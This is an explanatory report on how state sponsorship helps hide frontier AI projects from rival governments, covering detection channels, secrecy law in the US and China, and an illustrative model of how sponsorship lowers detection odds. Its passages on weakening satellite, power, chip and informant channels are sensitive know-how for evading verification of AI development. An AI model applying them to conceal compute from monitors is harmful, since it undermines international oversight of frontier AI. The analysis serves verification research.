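# How State Sponsorship Helps Conceal AI Development from Rival States

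## What a secret AI project must hide and how rivals look for it

In state-sponsored concealment of AI development, a government uses its own powers to hide a large AI project from other governments. State sponsorship includes financing the project, as an investor would, but also putting the work under secrecy law, giving it military land, supplying it with electricity from a state power company, and telling firms and newspapers to keep quiet about it. The rivals are the foreign governments, with their intelligence services, that want to know whether the project exists and how far it has got. A detection channel is any way they have of finding out, such as a satellite photograph, a customs record or an informant.

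This section is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. A small project hardly needs a state's help to stay hidden, since a few dozen chips fit in a server room. But training a frontier system is an industrial-scale project, and it leaves the same kinds of traces as other industrial projects.

### What frontier training takes

To train a model, engineers run a huge body of text and other data through it while computers adjust its internal numbers, called weights, a little at each step. This arithmetic is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the training of that year's most powerful systems at about 10²⁵ FLOP. Ordinary processors are far too slow for this, so developers use specialised chips: graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia,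 or custom designs such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium.

Because these chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual in training. If a cluster sustains 40 per cent of that peak, a fair working assumption, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 25 billion chip-seconds, or about a month on 10,000 H100s.

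Most other needs follow from the chips. The chips constantly exchange intermediate results over fast cables, so builders prefer to put them in one building or in several close together. They need electricity around the clock, and because nearly all of it becomes heat, they also need cooling equipment. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public list of the largest AI data centers, estimates that cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50 per cent to the power the computing equipment draws. The project also needs money, and people to design the training run, build the halls and keep the machines running. The workforce is large enough that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases three of its six proposed layers of verification on people rather than equipment.

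Epoch AI's figures for late November 2026 show how large the biggest sites have become. All four in the table are in the United States.

| Site | Owner | Power for computing equipment (MW) | Computing power (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 946 | 1,112,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

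The 96 sites on the list have a combined capacity of 15.1 gigawatts, or 19.6 with overhead, while New York City's demand peaks at 11 gigawatts. Colossus 2 could complete a 2024-sized training run in about six hours if its owner could use every chip for one job at the efficiency assumed above. How much a secret project has to hide therefore depends a good deal on its ambition. A government needs roughly 10 megawatts to reproduce the state of the art of 2024, and a hundred times as much to match the largest American sites.

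### Existence, location, purpose, size and capability

A government can keep several facts about an AI project secret at once: its existence, the location of its chips, its purpose, its size (computing power, measured in H100e), and the capability of the resulting model. Purpose can be hard to judge from outside, because a data center that trains a frontier model may look the same from the road as one that answers queries for a tax office.

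A government may lose some of these secrets and keep the others. The location of Lop Nur, China's nuclear testing site, is publicly known. Wasil and colleagues cite work by the Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental group that used commercial satellite images to reveal new tunnelling and drilling there. A rival therefore knows that work is under way and where. But Wasil and colleagues can describe the activity only as maintenance and "possible expansion", and a photograph of the surface cannot show what China means to do in the tunnels, on what scale or with what weapons.

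The size of an AI site is easier to judge from outside than its purpose, because the power and cooling equipment grow with the number of chips. The same chips can train a model one month and serve it to users the next, and Epoch AI defines the data centers on its list as places where owners may experiment on, train or deploy models, without saying which of these happens at each. Baker and colleagues therefore treat accounting for what known data centers are doing as a separate task from establishing that nobody has hidden ones. Capability is the hardest to observe, because it lies in the model's weights, which fit on a handful of disks. Even a cooperative government would struggle to prove how capable its model is or isn't. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the science of testing models is so young that verifiers may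 be unable to assess many important properties.

### The detection channels

Satellite imagery is the most familiar channel. Commercial satellites now resolve objects less than a metre across, and Wasil and colleagues expect them to pick out specialised cooling units and deliveries of computing equipment. Infrared sensors can also detect waste heat, which may reveal a large site even where its owner has hidden the machines from view. Epoch AI's list, which its analysts compile from high-resolution images and building permits, demonstrates the method fairly well, but the companies it covers mostly make no effort to hide. Wasil and colleagues note that a determined state could build underground halls or discharge the heat into a large body of water. A small enough data center also looks like an ordinary warehouse. Baker and colleagues class satellite images among the "less robust" supplements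 to their main layers.

A rival who knows how much energy reaches a site can estimate how much computation it performs. Wasil and colleagues distinguish passive monitoring, which relies on grid data obtained through espionage, from active monitoring, which uses devices that measure activity on the grid. The estimate is coarse. By Epoch AI's figures, New Carlisle uses about 1.27 kilowatts per H100e and Colossus 2 about 0.85, so an unidentified data center drawing 1,000 megawatts could have anywhere between 790,000 and 1.18 million H100e. The rival would also first have to rule out other heavy users of power, such as aluminium smelters. Some economists have applied similar reasoning to whole countries, taking gaps between China's reported growth and its energy consumption as a sign that the growth figures were too high.

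Rivals can also track chips, which Scher and Thiergart think is more promising than searching for secret buildings. They expect advances in distributed training to let separate data centers train one model together, so that clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run. Covert sites may also be hard to find, whereas chips come from a narrow supply chain that governments can watch. In chip accounting, a rival counts the chips a country has made or imported, subtracts those whose use is known, and tries to find out where the rest went. Customs records can supply some of the figures, and Wasil and colleagues would look for a sudden surge of imports far beyond what a region's declared facilities require. This method can estimate how many chips are missing but not whether they are in a hidden data center, in a warehouse, or with a smuggler's customers. It is also less reliable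 when a state makes its own chips or uses older ones.

Payments also leave a trail. Banks can flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, much as American banks already report suspicious transactions to the Treasury's financial-crimes unit, though a buyer can try to hide its purchases behind shell companies. Anyone can read building permits, company accounts, job advertisements and local news stories about a new substation. Baker and colleagues treat these open sources, like satellite images, as a supplement, but in an open society outsiders often start with them.

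Human sources can report what cameras can't record, such as what the machines are for and how good the model is. Wasil and colleagues suggest offering financial rewards to employees, contractors and local residents who provide information. They cite a programme run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, which pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties that their information brings in. They concede that a determined adversary may physically or digitally block its staff from contacting anyone. Baker and colleagues say whistleblowing has the advantage of needing no new technology, but they call its effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are.

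Intelligence services also intercept communications and break into computer networks. Baker and colleagues group this signals and cyber intelligence with human agents as one layer, and think it could help with every verification task, from finding a hidden site to learning what a known site is running. They note that it has ample precedent and that a state can do it alone, but also that it is adversarial, its yield is uncertain, and third parties have trouble checking it. A government that accuses a rival based on an intercept may be unable to show it to anyone.

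### Channels that need the host state and channels that do not

All three reports were written with treaties in mind, and their categories reflect this. Wasil and colleagues sort methods into those a state can use alone ("national technical means", a term from arms control), those that require access to sites, and those that require rules about chip design. A rival with no treaty to invoke needs a slightly different distinction, between host-dependent channels, which work only if the state where the project is located allows them or publishes the data, and independent channels, which work without that state's consent.

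The two ways of sorting disagree about energy and customs data, which Wasil and colleagues count as national technical means. That label fits grid data stolen by spies and export records kept by a chip-selling country, but not the host's own published electricity statistics or import figures, which the host can stop publishing. Most channels include some information that depends on the host's disclosure and some that doesn't.

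| Channel | Independent form | Host-dependent form |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | Pictures and heat readings from orbit | None needed, though a treaty can forbid interference |
| Power use | Stolen grid data, estimates from heat | Published statistics, meters on site |
| Chip supply | Foreign makers' sales, exporters' customs records | The host's import records, output of its own chip plants |
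| Money, public records and press | Records of foreign banks and suppliers | Permits, company filings, local reporting |
| Human sources | Recruited agents, defectors | Protected whistleblowing, interviews with staff |
| Signals and cyber intelligence | Interception, network intrusion | None |
| Inspection | None | Visits to data centers, chip plants and developers |

A foreign manufacturer could build location reporting into its chips without the host state's consent. Each chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the timing of its replies would indicate where it is. But the host has physical control of the chips, and Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracts a chip's private key, the secret code that proves its identity, could fake its location. Inspection is technically the simplest method. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could start counting chips and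 installing cameras at once if a government let them in.

Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, a state's failure to cooperate may itself support a presumption that it is breaking the rules. That presumption makes sense only where the state has accepted a duty to cooperate, and the United States and China have accepted no such duty to each other on AI.

### The US-China dialogue

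Scher and Thiergart suggest that their report could answer the question of how Washington and Beijing would verify each other's compliance with a bilateral agreement on AI. Baker and colleagues argue that states may decline to limit their own AI work if they cannot trust others to do the same. A hidden state project would make such trust misplaced. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said on 24 September 2026 that the two governments had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States that week resulted in a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a further round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House calls the arrangement the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz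 (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

The talks have since moved, but hardly towards limits. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must take part in any major military decision involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting contains this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The same week,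 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

The Taiwanese news site UDN, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave 27 November as the date of the next round of talks, and neither government appears to have published an account of it yet. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Under the terms made public so far, neither government may inspect the other's data centers or demand its chip records, so each has to rely on independent channels and whatever the other still chooses to publish.

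## What it means for a state to multiply concealment

A company that wants to hide a large AI project has to hide it from its own government first. The forum post *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* notes that in the European Union, the developer of a model trained with more than about 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the AI Office, which supervises such models, without undue delay. If the developer keeps quiet, the state can still find out. Inspectors can visit its buildings and courts can order it to hand over documents. Its electricity supplier knows how much power it uses, and its bank knows whom it pays. The post proposes monitoring modelled on anti-money-laundering (AML) rules to find undeclared data centers and training runs.

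Many companies also keep their machines in colocation data centers, which they share with other tenants. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, colocation accounts for more than 90 per cent of public data centers and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. Lawfare warns that a developer may be training its best model inches from a Chinese tenant's equipment, and that a tenant or short-term contractor with regular access could plant surveillance devices.

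### From regulator to accomplice

If the government sponsors the project, its inspectors and courts have no reason to look for it, officials can tell the power company and the bank to help keep it quiet, and the project can have a building to itself. An engineer who objects to a company's secret project can report it to the authorities, but in a state project the authorities ordered the work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes secure, anonymous reporting channels to fill this gap, along with public declarations by world leaders that taking part in covert frontier development is a serious offence even on a superior's orders. A rival could also pay informants, though *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, concedes that this may look like paying citizens to betray their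 own countries.

Not every government can get every intermediary to help conceal a project. Weijers, Veld and Baker studied 775 data center projects outside the United States and estimated that American companies operate 48 per cent of them, weighted by investment, which they call an initial estimate from public data. These companies are subject to American law wherever their data centers are, so a government that used them for a secret project would be relying on companies that the US government can question. China and the United States have large operators of their own, so they face this problem much less.

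That leaves foreign intelligence services, which the host can also hinder. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that a state can refuse aircraft access to its airspace and that a search of electricity records needs the utility's cooperation. Their paper does not address how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing its own rules honestly. Nuclear inspectors have faced that question for decades. According to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, an inspection system designed around declared sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and inspectors looking for secret sites start largely from tips from national intelligence agencies.

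### The multiplier and a worked example

The concealment multiplier measures how much a sponsor helps. It is a state-backed project's chance of staying undetected, divided by the chance that the same project would have if a private firm ran it, over the same period. To calculate it, suppose that each detection channel has some probability p of exposing the project within a year, and that the channels work independently. The project stays hidden only if every one of them fails:

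chance of staying hidden = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The probabilities in this table are invented. They only illustrate the arithmetic.

| Channel | Yearly chance of exposing a firm | Yearly chance of exposing a state project | How much the sponsor improves the odds of escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 0.5 | 0.3 | × 1.40 |
| Power use | 0.4 | 0.05 | × 1.58 |
| Chip supply | 0.5 | 0.15 | × 1.70 |
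| Public records and press | 0.6 | 0.05 | × 2.38 |
| Insiders | 0.3 | 0.1 | × 1.29 |
| Signals and cyber intelligence | 0.2 | 0.2 | × 1.00 |
| **Chance of escaping all six** | **3.4%** | **38.7%** | **× 11.5** |

The multiplier is about 11.5 because the sponsor's moderate advantages on several channels multiply together. Its advantage on any single channel is at most a factor of 2.4. The sponsor can close only some of these channels. If it shut off power data and public records completely, the state project's chance of staying hidden for the year would rise only from 38.7 to 42.8 per cent, because satellites, foreign chip records, recruited agents and intercepts could still expose it.

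At the same yearly rates, the state project has only about a 6 per cent chance of staying hidden for three years, and the firm has about a 0.004 per cent chance. The multiplier over three years is therefore roughly 1,500, even though the rival will probably find the state project. For this reason, a multiplier is informative only alongside the chance of staying hidden. The benefit can also be measured in months. If the risk is spread evenly over the year, the firm has an even chance of being discovered within about two and a half months and the state project within about nine, which is roughly three and a half times as long.

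The comparison also somewhat overstates the state's advantage. It counts a firm as detected when its own regulator catches it, but that regulator may not tell anyone abroad, and the government might even take over the project in secret. If only discoveries that reach a rival count, the firm is more likely to stay hidden and the multiplier is smaller.

The forum post *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* uses a similar idea from cryptography, the "covert adversary", who will cheat only if nobody notices. A covert adversary loses by slipping up once, so a defender gains from adding more layers of detection. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. In the example, a penalty just over the gain would deter the firm, while the state would have to expect a penalty of about 1.6 times the gain. But two governments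 that have signed no limits on AI have no agreed penalty for secrecy, and the main effect of exposure may be that the rival works faster.

The formula also treats the project's design as fixed, but the government hiding the project chooses it. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will pick the route with the lowest chance of detection, so a verification system is only as good as its coverage of that route. A government can choose between one large site, many small ones, and unreported work in a publicly known data center. A rival therefore needs to estimate the chance that the best-hidden of these options stays undetected.

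### Shared guards and shared leaks

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that the channels are independent, though it has some support. Koopmanschap and Barten call satellite images and power monitoring independent, because a data center that looks like an ordinary building may still draw an unusual amount of electricity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* likewise treats images as independent information that can confirm the contents of incomplete public listings.

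However, confirming a known site is easier than finding an unknown one. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI explains that some data centers are so obscure that its analysts won't find news, rumours or database entries leading to them. Satellite images are then not much help, because the analysts don't know where to look. A government that silences the local press therefore also makes satellite images less useful. An intelligence agency with its own satellites depends less on newspapers than Epoch AI does, but it still has to choose which places to examine closely.

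A state's security service creates another link between the channels, because the same organisation may vet the staff, guard the site and protect the computer network. The quality of its work then affects several channels at once. In the extreme case, each channel keeps its probability from the table, but the same lapses trigger all of them, so the weaker channels never catch anything that the strongest one misses. The firm then has a 40 per cent chance of staying hidden for the year, and the state project has a 70 per cent chance. Both are safer than before, but the multiplier falls from 11.5 to 1.75. The true multiplier presumably lies between these values, but nobody has measured it.

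The quality of a security service also persists from year to year. Suppose the rival cannot tell whether it faces a good service, which gives the project a 60 per cent chance of surviving each year, or a poor one, which gives it about 17 per cent. The average is still close to 38.7 per cent, but the chance of lasting three years rises from 6 to about 11 per cent, because a project that has survived its first years is more likely to be one of the well-guarded ones.

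A defector who names a town tells satellite operators where to point their cameras and hackers whose network to attack, so one successful detection raises the other probabilities well above their values in the table. Attempts to close one channel can also open another. Baker and colleagues give the example of a data center built under water to escape satellites. Few companies have the experience to build one, and their employees become possible informants. A sponsor that hides more therefore often has to trust more people, and the forum post *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* adds that more important secrets are more likely to leak.

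### The attention a state project attracts

A rival has more reason to look for a government's secret project than for a company's, especially if it suspects a military purpose. The table leaves this out and assumes the same foreign search effort for both. If the rival instead doubled its effort on images, chips, insiders and signals, and the second effort were as good as the first and independent of it, the state project's chance of staying hidden for a year would drop from 38.7 to about 17 per cent, and the multiplier from 11.5 to about 5. A little under four times the effort would cancel the sponsor's advantage. The effort needed is probably greater, because real searches have diminishing returns. For example, a second satellite pass over a windowless hall adds little to the first.

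It is less clear how much extra attention a state project attracts. Until a rival hears of the project, it can only watch the country more closely, which exposes private developers there too. Leading companies may already be prime targets. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that China's ruling party has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier AI laboratory in the United States. The paper makes this allegation while arguing for tighter security, but if it is even half right, the table's insider and signal figures for the firm are too low, and moving the work under state protection would help more than the table suggests.

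Counter-intelligence may improve too. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, says that security services could adapt crime-prediction software to predict where foreign case officers, who recruit and run agents, will operate. The article nevertheless predicts that human sources will become more important, because AI will flood the information environment with disinformation and may make electronic communications less secure. Better counter-intelligence would weaken the insider channel, while the greater importance of human sources would strengthen it, and both effects would be strongest in a state with a large domestic security service.

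### Suspicion, proof and false alarms

The discussion so far has assumed that detection is yes or no, but an intelligence analyst more often has a clue that fits a secret data center and several other things. Scher and Thiergart, for example, note that some ways of sensing underground construction cannot by themselves tell a data center from other tunnels or bunkers. Analysts can express the strength of such a clue as a likelihood ratio, which is how often the clue appears when there is a secret data center, divided by how often it appears when there isn't one.

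Even a strong clue may do little to identify a secret site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, and other heavy users of power add to the number of sites a rival must check. Suppose that a rival is checking 1,000 sites, one of which is secret, and has a clue that appears at 80 per cent of secret sites and 4 per cent of ordinary ones, a likelihood ratio of 20. The clue will flag about 40 ordinary sites, and any flagged site has only a 2 per cent chance of being the secret one. If a site also shows a second, independent clue of the same strength, the chance rises to 29 per cent, and a third such clue raises it to 89 per cent.

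A sponsor can weaken this inference without removing the clues. If a state owns so many similar-looking facilities that each clue also appears at 16 per cent of ordinary sites, the likelihood ratio for each clue drops to 5. A rival that finds all three clues at a site would then estimate only an 11 per cent chance that it is a covert AI project.

Seeing no sign of a project is evidence that it doesn't exist, though weaker evidence if a state could be hiding it. On the invented figures, a rival that starts at even odds and sees nothing for a year should lower its estimate to 28 per cent for a state project and about 3 per cent for a firm's. Silence can never count as evidence that a project exists. Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, comes close to treating it that way. He suggests that a Chinese military complex, which he takes to be a hardened command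 center, may also hide a data center campus for artificial general intelligence. He says plainly that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, then adds that China would of course conceal any evidence. The possibility of concealment means that the lack of evidence doesn't rule out the campus, but it gives no reason to believe the campus exists.

How sure a government must be before it acts is a political decision. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes the test-ban talks of 1963, when seismologists could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. Washington and Moscow disagreed about how many inspections would settle the doubtful cases. Neither side's number came from a scientist; each reflected how much doubt a government would accept. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

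State sponsorship probably multiplies concealment more when a rival waits for proof than when it acts on suspicion. Proof requires knowing what happens inside the building, where a sponsor has most control. Epoch AI concedes on its website, as quoted by 404 Media, that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses the machines or how much they use them. A rival that acts on suspicion will catch more state projects but also accuse more innocent sites.

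### A formal model from nuclear proliferation

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model a related contest, between technologies that help a state build nuclear weapons in secret and technologies that help others notice. They give each side a score and subtract detection from concealment. The starting scores are 20 for concealment and 50 for detection, a gap of −30. Concealment then grows along a smooth curve towards a ceiling of 120, while detection improves in occasional jumps, because governments have tended to upgrade their methods only after a crisis. The chance of detection follows from the gap x:

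chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4x))

(The article first prints this curve without the constant and with the sign reversed, which would make better concealment easier to detect. The version above fits the article's argument.) The curve is steep. The chance of detection is 89 per cent when the searchers lead by five points and 21 per cent when they trail by five, and it never falls below 10 per cent.

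Allison and Herzog assume that the world's states together start an average of one secret weapons programme every 20 years. They calculate that the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years, R(10), is 0.17 if AI progress levels off, 0.26 if concealment technology doubles about every two years and 0.40 if it doubles every seven months. These are totals for all states. Dividing them by the 0.5 attempts expected in a decade approximates a single attempt's chance of escaping notice, which is about 34, 52 and 80 per cent respectively.

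The model does not treat sponsorship separately, because all its proliferators are states. But if one reads its detection chance as a yearly figure, its curve can convert the multiplier into percentage points of detection chance. The gap between the firm's 3.4 per cent and the state's 38.7 per cent then equals about seven points. Allison and Herzog assume two ordinary detection upgrades over the coming decade, which add five and four points. On that reading, ten years of routine improvement in detection could roughly offset a sponsor's advantage.

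The permanent minimum chance of detection carries over well, and it matters more in the yearly formula than in the original. Allison and Herzog test each attempt once, whereas a data center is exposed for as long as it runs. If the minimum is 10 per cent a year, a project has only a 35 per cent chance of lasting a decade, even if its yearly risk never rises above that minimum. The sizes of the effects are less reliable. Allison and Herzog describe the model as a way to structure analysis, not as a forecast, and they concede that real decisions to build a bomb are not independent events. One of their sensitivity results also looks wrong. They report that raising the minimum from 10 to 15 per cent halves the risk in the fastest scenarios, but their own formula gives a fall of about 6 per cent. Published models of covert AI projects also rest on judgement. *Additional research for Plan A* says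 that members of its team had different intuitions about its model and that the team remains substantially uncertain.

In Allison and Herzog's model, the number of attempts also depends on the chance of success. When concealment is far ahead of detection, states that had held back begin to try, and the rate of attempts can reach up to four times its starting value. In the fastest scenario, this raises R(10) from 0.40 to 1.44. The multiplier leaves out this effect because it compares two projects that already exist. A government that believes its powers make secrecy easy may start a project it would otherwise not have attempted, even if that belief is wrong.

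## Classified status and the control of people, money and oversight

A government can classify an AI project before buying any chips. Once an official signs the decision, anyone who describes the work to an outsider commits a crime. The decision governs what employees may say, what auditors and judges may see, and how the spending appears in the public accounts, but it does not hide anything from satellites.

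### How classification works

The official first decides how much harm a leak would do. Under the National People's Congress's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), information is top secret if a leak would cause extremely serious harm, secret if it would cause serious harm, and confidential if it would cause harm. The American levels have the same names and nearly the same definitions.

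The government then decides who may know about the work by requiring a clearance, which investigators grant after looking into a candidate's finances, family and foreign contacts. For a project with military potential, *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report by the firm Gladstone AI, recommends adding detailed travel histories, continuous monitoring of communications and inspection of personal phones and laptops. The CIA and the National Security Agency give all their staff lie-detector tests, although *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that scientists have not shown these to be reliable for screening.

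A clearance alone does not give its holder access to a classified file, because the holder must also need the information for the job. For the most sensitive work, a government also divides a project into compartments so that each worker knows only part of it. In an AI project, a purchasing officer might know how many chips arrived but not what they are for. A researcher might improve the training data without learning which city the machines are in. Only a small group would know how the parts fit together.

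Compartments suit procurement and construction better than AI engineering. Workers can buy electrical transformers and pour concrete without knowing anything about AI, but engineers diagnosing a failing training run may have to look at the data, code and hardware together. Gladstone AI concedes that strict personnel security slows research and frustrates researchers. A sponsor in a hurry will be tempted to give more people access to more of the project.

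The government pays for the project through a secret budget and exempts it from procedures that would reveal it, such as open tendering, environmental review and freedom-of-information requests.

### The American instruments

Under the executive order that governs ordinary classification, the US government can classify information that it owns, produces or controls. This covers a project it runs or pays for, but not an idea that a private researcher has independently. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" Restricted Data by default, whoever produced it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that whether the doctrine is constitutional remains unresolved. In 1979 the government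 sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

American law has no equivalent for AI research. A sponsor would have to bring the researchers into government work or ask Congress for a new statute. It could also use the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which allows agencies to forbid an inventor to publish or even use an invention. Agencies have issued hundreds of these orders on cryptography. But the act covers only people who apply for a patent, so an AI developer can avoid an order by keeping its methods to itself.

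If the Defense Department ran the project, it would probably set up a special access program, which has its own list of admitted people and stricter rules than its classification level would normally require. Federal law requires the department to report on such programmes to the congressional defence committees every year. The Secretary of Defense can waive the full report if it would harm national security, and then only the chair and the senior opposition member of each committee receive the details. Congress sets funding for these programmes in classified annexes to its budget and authorisation bills.

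An employee who discloses defence information without permission faces up to ten years in prison under the Espionage Act. Spying for a foreign government can bring a life sentence or, in some cases, death.

### The Chinese instruments

China's State Secrets Law is broad enough that the country doesn't need a born-secret doctrine. The law lists science and technology among the subjects that can be secret, along with economic development and anything else the national secrecy department designates. It lets the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, define the scope of military secrets. Every company and citizen must guard state secrets, whether or not they work for the government.

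China's legislature revised the State Secrets Law in February 2024, and the changes took effect that May. Ross's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) says the revision keeps the original, broad definition of a state secret. The Atlas News' *China Passes Revised Keeping State Secrets Law* (2024) calls a new category, "work secrets", the most significant change, while Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that the revision mostly makes the text clearer. The disagreement hardly matters for a state AI project, because the older categories already cover such projects.

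The National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) does more to cut off a rival's sources. It defines espionage to include illegally providing documents or data "related to national security or interests" in collusion with a foreign organisation, even if they are unclassified. The law firm Pillsbury reads this as giving such information the protection state secrets already had. On that reading, an engineer who gave a foreign contact an unclassified electricity bill for the project could be guilty of espionage.

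Citizens must report espionage. The authorities reward significant contributions and keep informants' names confidential. State security officers can examine electronic devices, obtain documents and inspect suspects' property, and the same law requires telecommunications, internet and delivery companies to help with their investigations.

| Purpose | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Making AI research secret | Classification of work the government owns or controls; secrecy orders on patents | Science and technology as state secrets, in any organisation |
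| Limiting who knows | Clearances, compartments, special access programs | Approved staff, closed-off premises, extra duties for bodies vulnerable to espionage |
| Keeping former staff quiet | Lifelong secrecy agreements | Limits on new jobs and foreign travel for a set period |
| Hiding the money | Classified annexes, agency budgets with few public details | Exemption of state secrets from budget publication |
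| Oversight outside the project | A few members of Congress, inspectors general, some judges | Party and state bodies |

### What secrecy law closes

Secrecy law leaves almost no lawful way to report wrongdoing to outsiders. An American intelligence employee who suspects wrongdoing may go to an inspector general or, through set procedures, to the congressional intelligence committees, but not to a newspaper or a foreign government. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement* would change this by voiding secrecy agreements that prevent reports of violations. Its members would have to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and arrange safe passage. Without such a treaty, a Chinese engineer who wrote to an international AI inspectorate would risk an espionage charge.

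Outside auditors lose access too. A 1949 law lets the CIA's director account for some spending with only a signed certificate. Since 2018, federal accounting rules have also let agencies move or omit figures in their published financial statements to protect classified activities.

Litigation would normally be another way to uncover secret work, because each side can demand documents from the other. Since 1953, however, the US Supreme Court has recognised a state-secrets privilege that lets the government withhold evidence from a trial. In 1981 the court held that the Navy did not have to reveal whether it had studied the environmental effects of storing nuclear weapons at a site in Hawaii, because it could not disclose whether it planned to store them there. Companies in China also have to be careful with foreign lawsuits. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State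 Secrets* (2024) advises them to adjust how they handle litigation discovery and due diligence, and warns that Hong Kong's new security ordinance essentially extends the mainland's rules to the city.

The closures are more effective against the public than against foreign intelligence services, which seldom rely on lawful disclosure. They still hinder those services, which use leaks to newspapers and documents from lawsuits to decide where to send their spies.

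Secret budgets conceal a small project far better than a large one. *An International Agreement* prices 16 H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the 10,000 chips needed for a 2024-sized training run would cost a little over $300 million, or 0.3 per cent of the roughly $106 billion in published funding for US intelligence agencies in the 2024 fiscal year. A million H100e would cost $31 billion, close to a third of that funding, excluding buildings and electricity. Newer chips cost less per H100e, but the sum would still be hard to fit into an existing secret budget without cutting other programmes, whose managers would notice. Gladstone AI doubts that the government could pay for a full national project alone and suggests having private investors cover much of the cost, but they would expect some information about the project.

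Secret budgets can also leak. In 2013 *The Washington Post* published details of that year's $52.6 billion American intelligence budget, which Edward Snowden, a contractor with a clearance, had copied along with many other secret files. Compartments had not stopped him, partly because systems administrators like him need broad access to do their jobs.

### Oversight inside the secret

A government can keep some checks on a classified project without telling the public. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes several for an American project to build artificial general intelligence. They include a board that could stop new training runs, an internal audit team, and a separate team to estimate the risk of catastrophe. Technical staff could raise safety concerns through a formal dissent channel, where a representative would speak for them to keep them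 anonymous.

Each of these bodies adds people who could leak, but a dissent channel may prevent more leaks than it causes. An engineer who believes the next model is dangerous has less reason to go to a journalist if they can get a decision from someone with authority over the project. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the channel to resolve disputes, not just record them. A sponsor that abolishes internal oversight to protect secrecy may therefore make its most knowledgeable employees more likely to leak.

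### Spies, defectors and interception

Criminal penalties deter people from spying for a rival, but they cannot stop the rival from trying to recruit them. A person with a clearance can also be a spy, as the Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project showed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* puts whistleblowers first among its methods for finding covert projects, followed by intelligence gathering. Scher and Thiergart also expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, but Baker and colleagues are less sure.

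The quality of a state's security service probably matters more than the wording of its secrecy laws. The best-known evidence comes from China. In 2017 *The New York Times* reported that Chinese authorities had killed or imprisoned as many as 20 CIA sources between 2010 and 2012. American investigators disagreed about whether a former CIA officer had betrayed the sources or China had broken into the system the agency used to communicate with them. In either case, a good security service had largely cut off the CIA's human sources in China for some years, more than a decade before the legislature revised the two secrecy laws.

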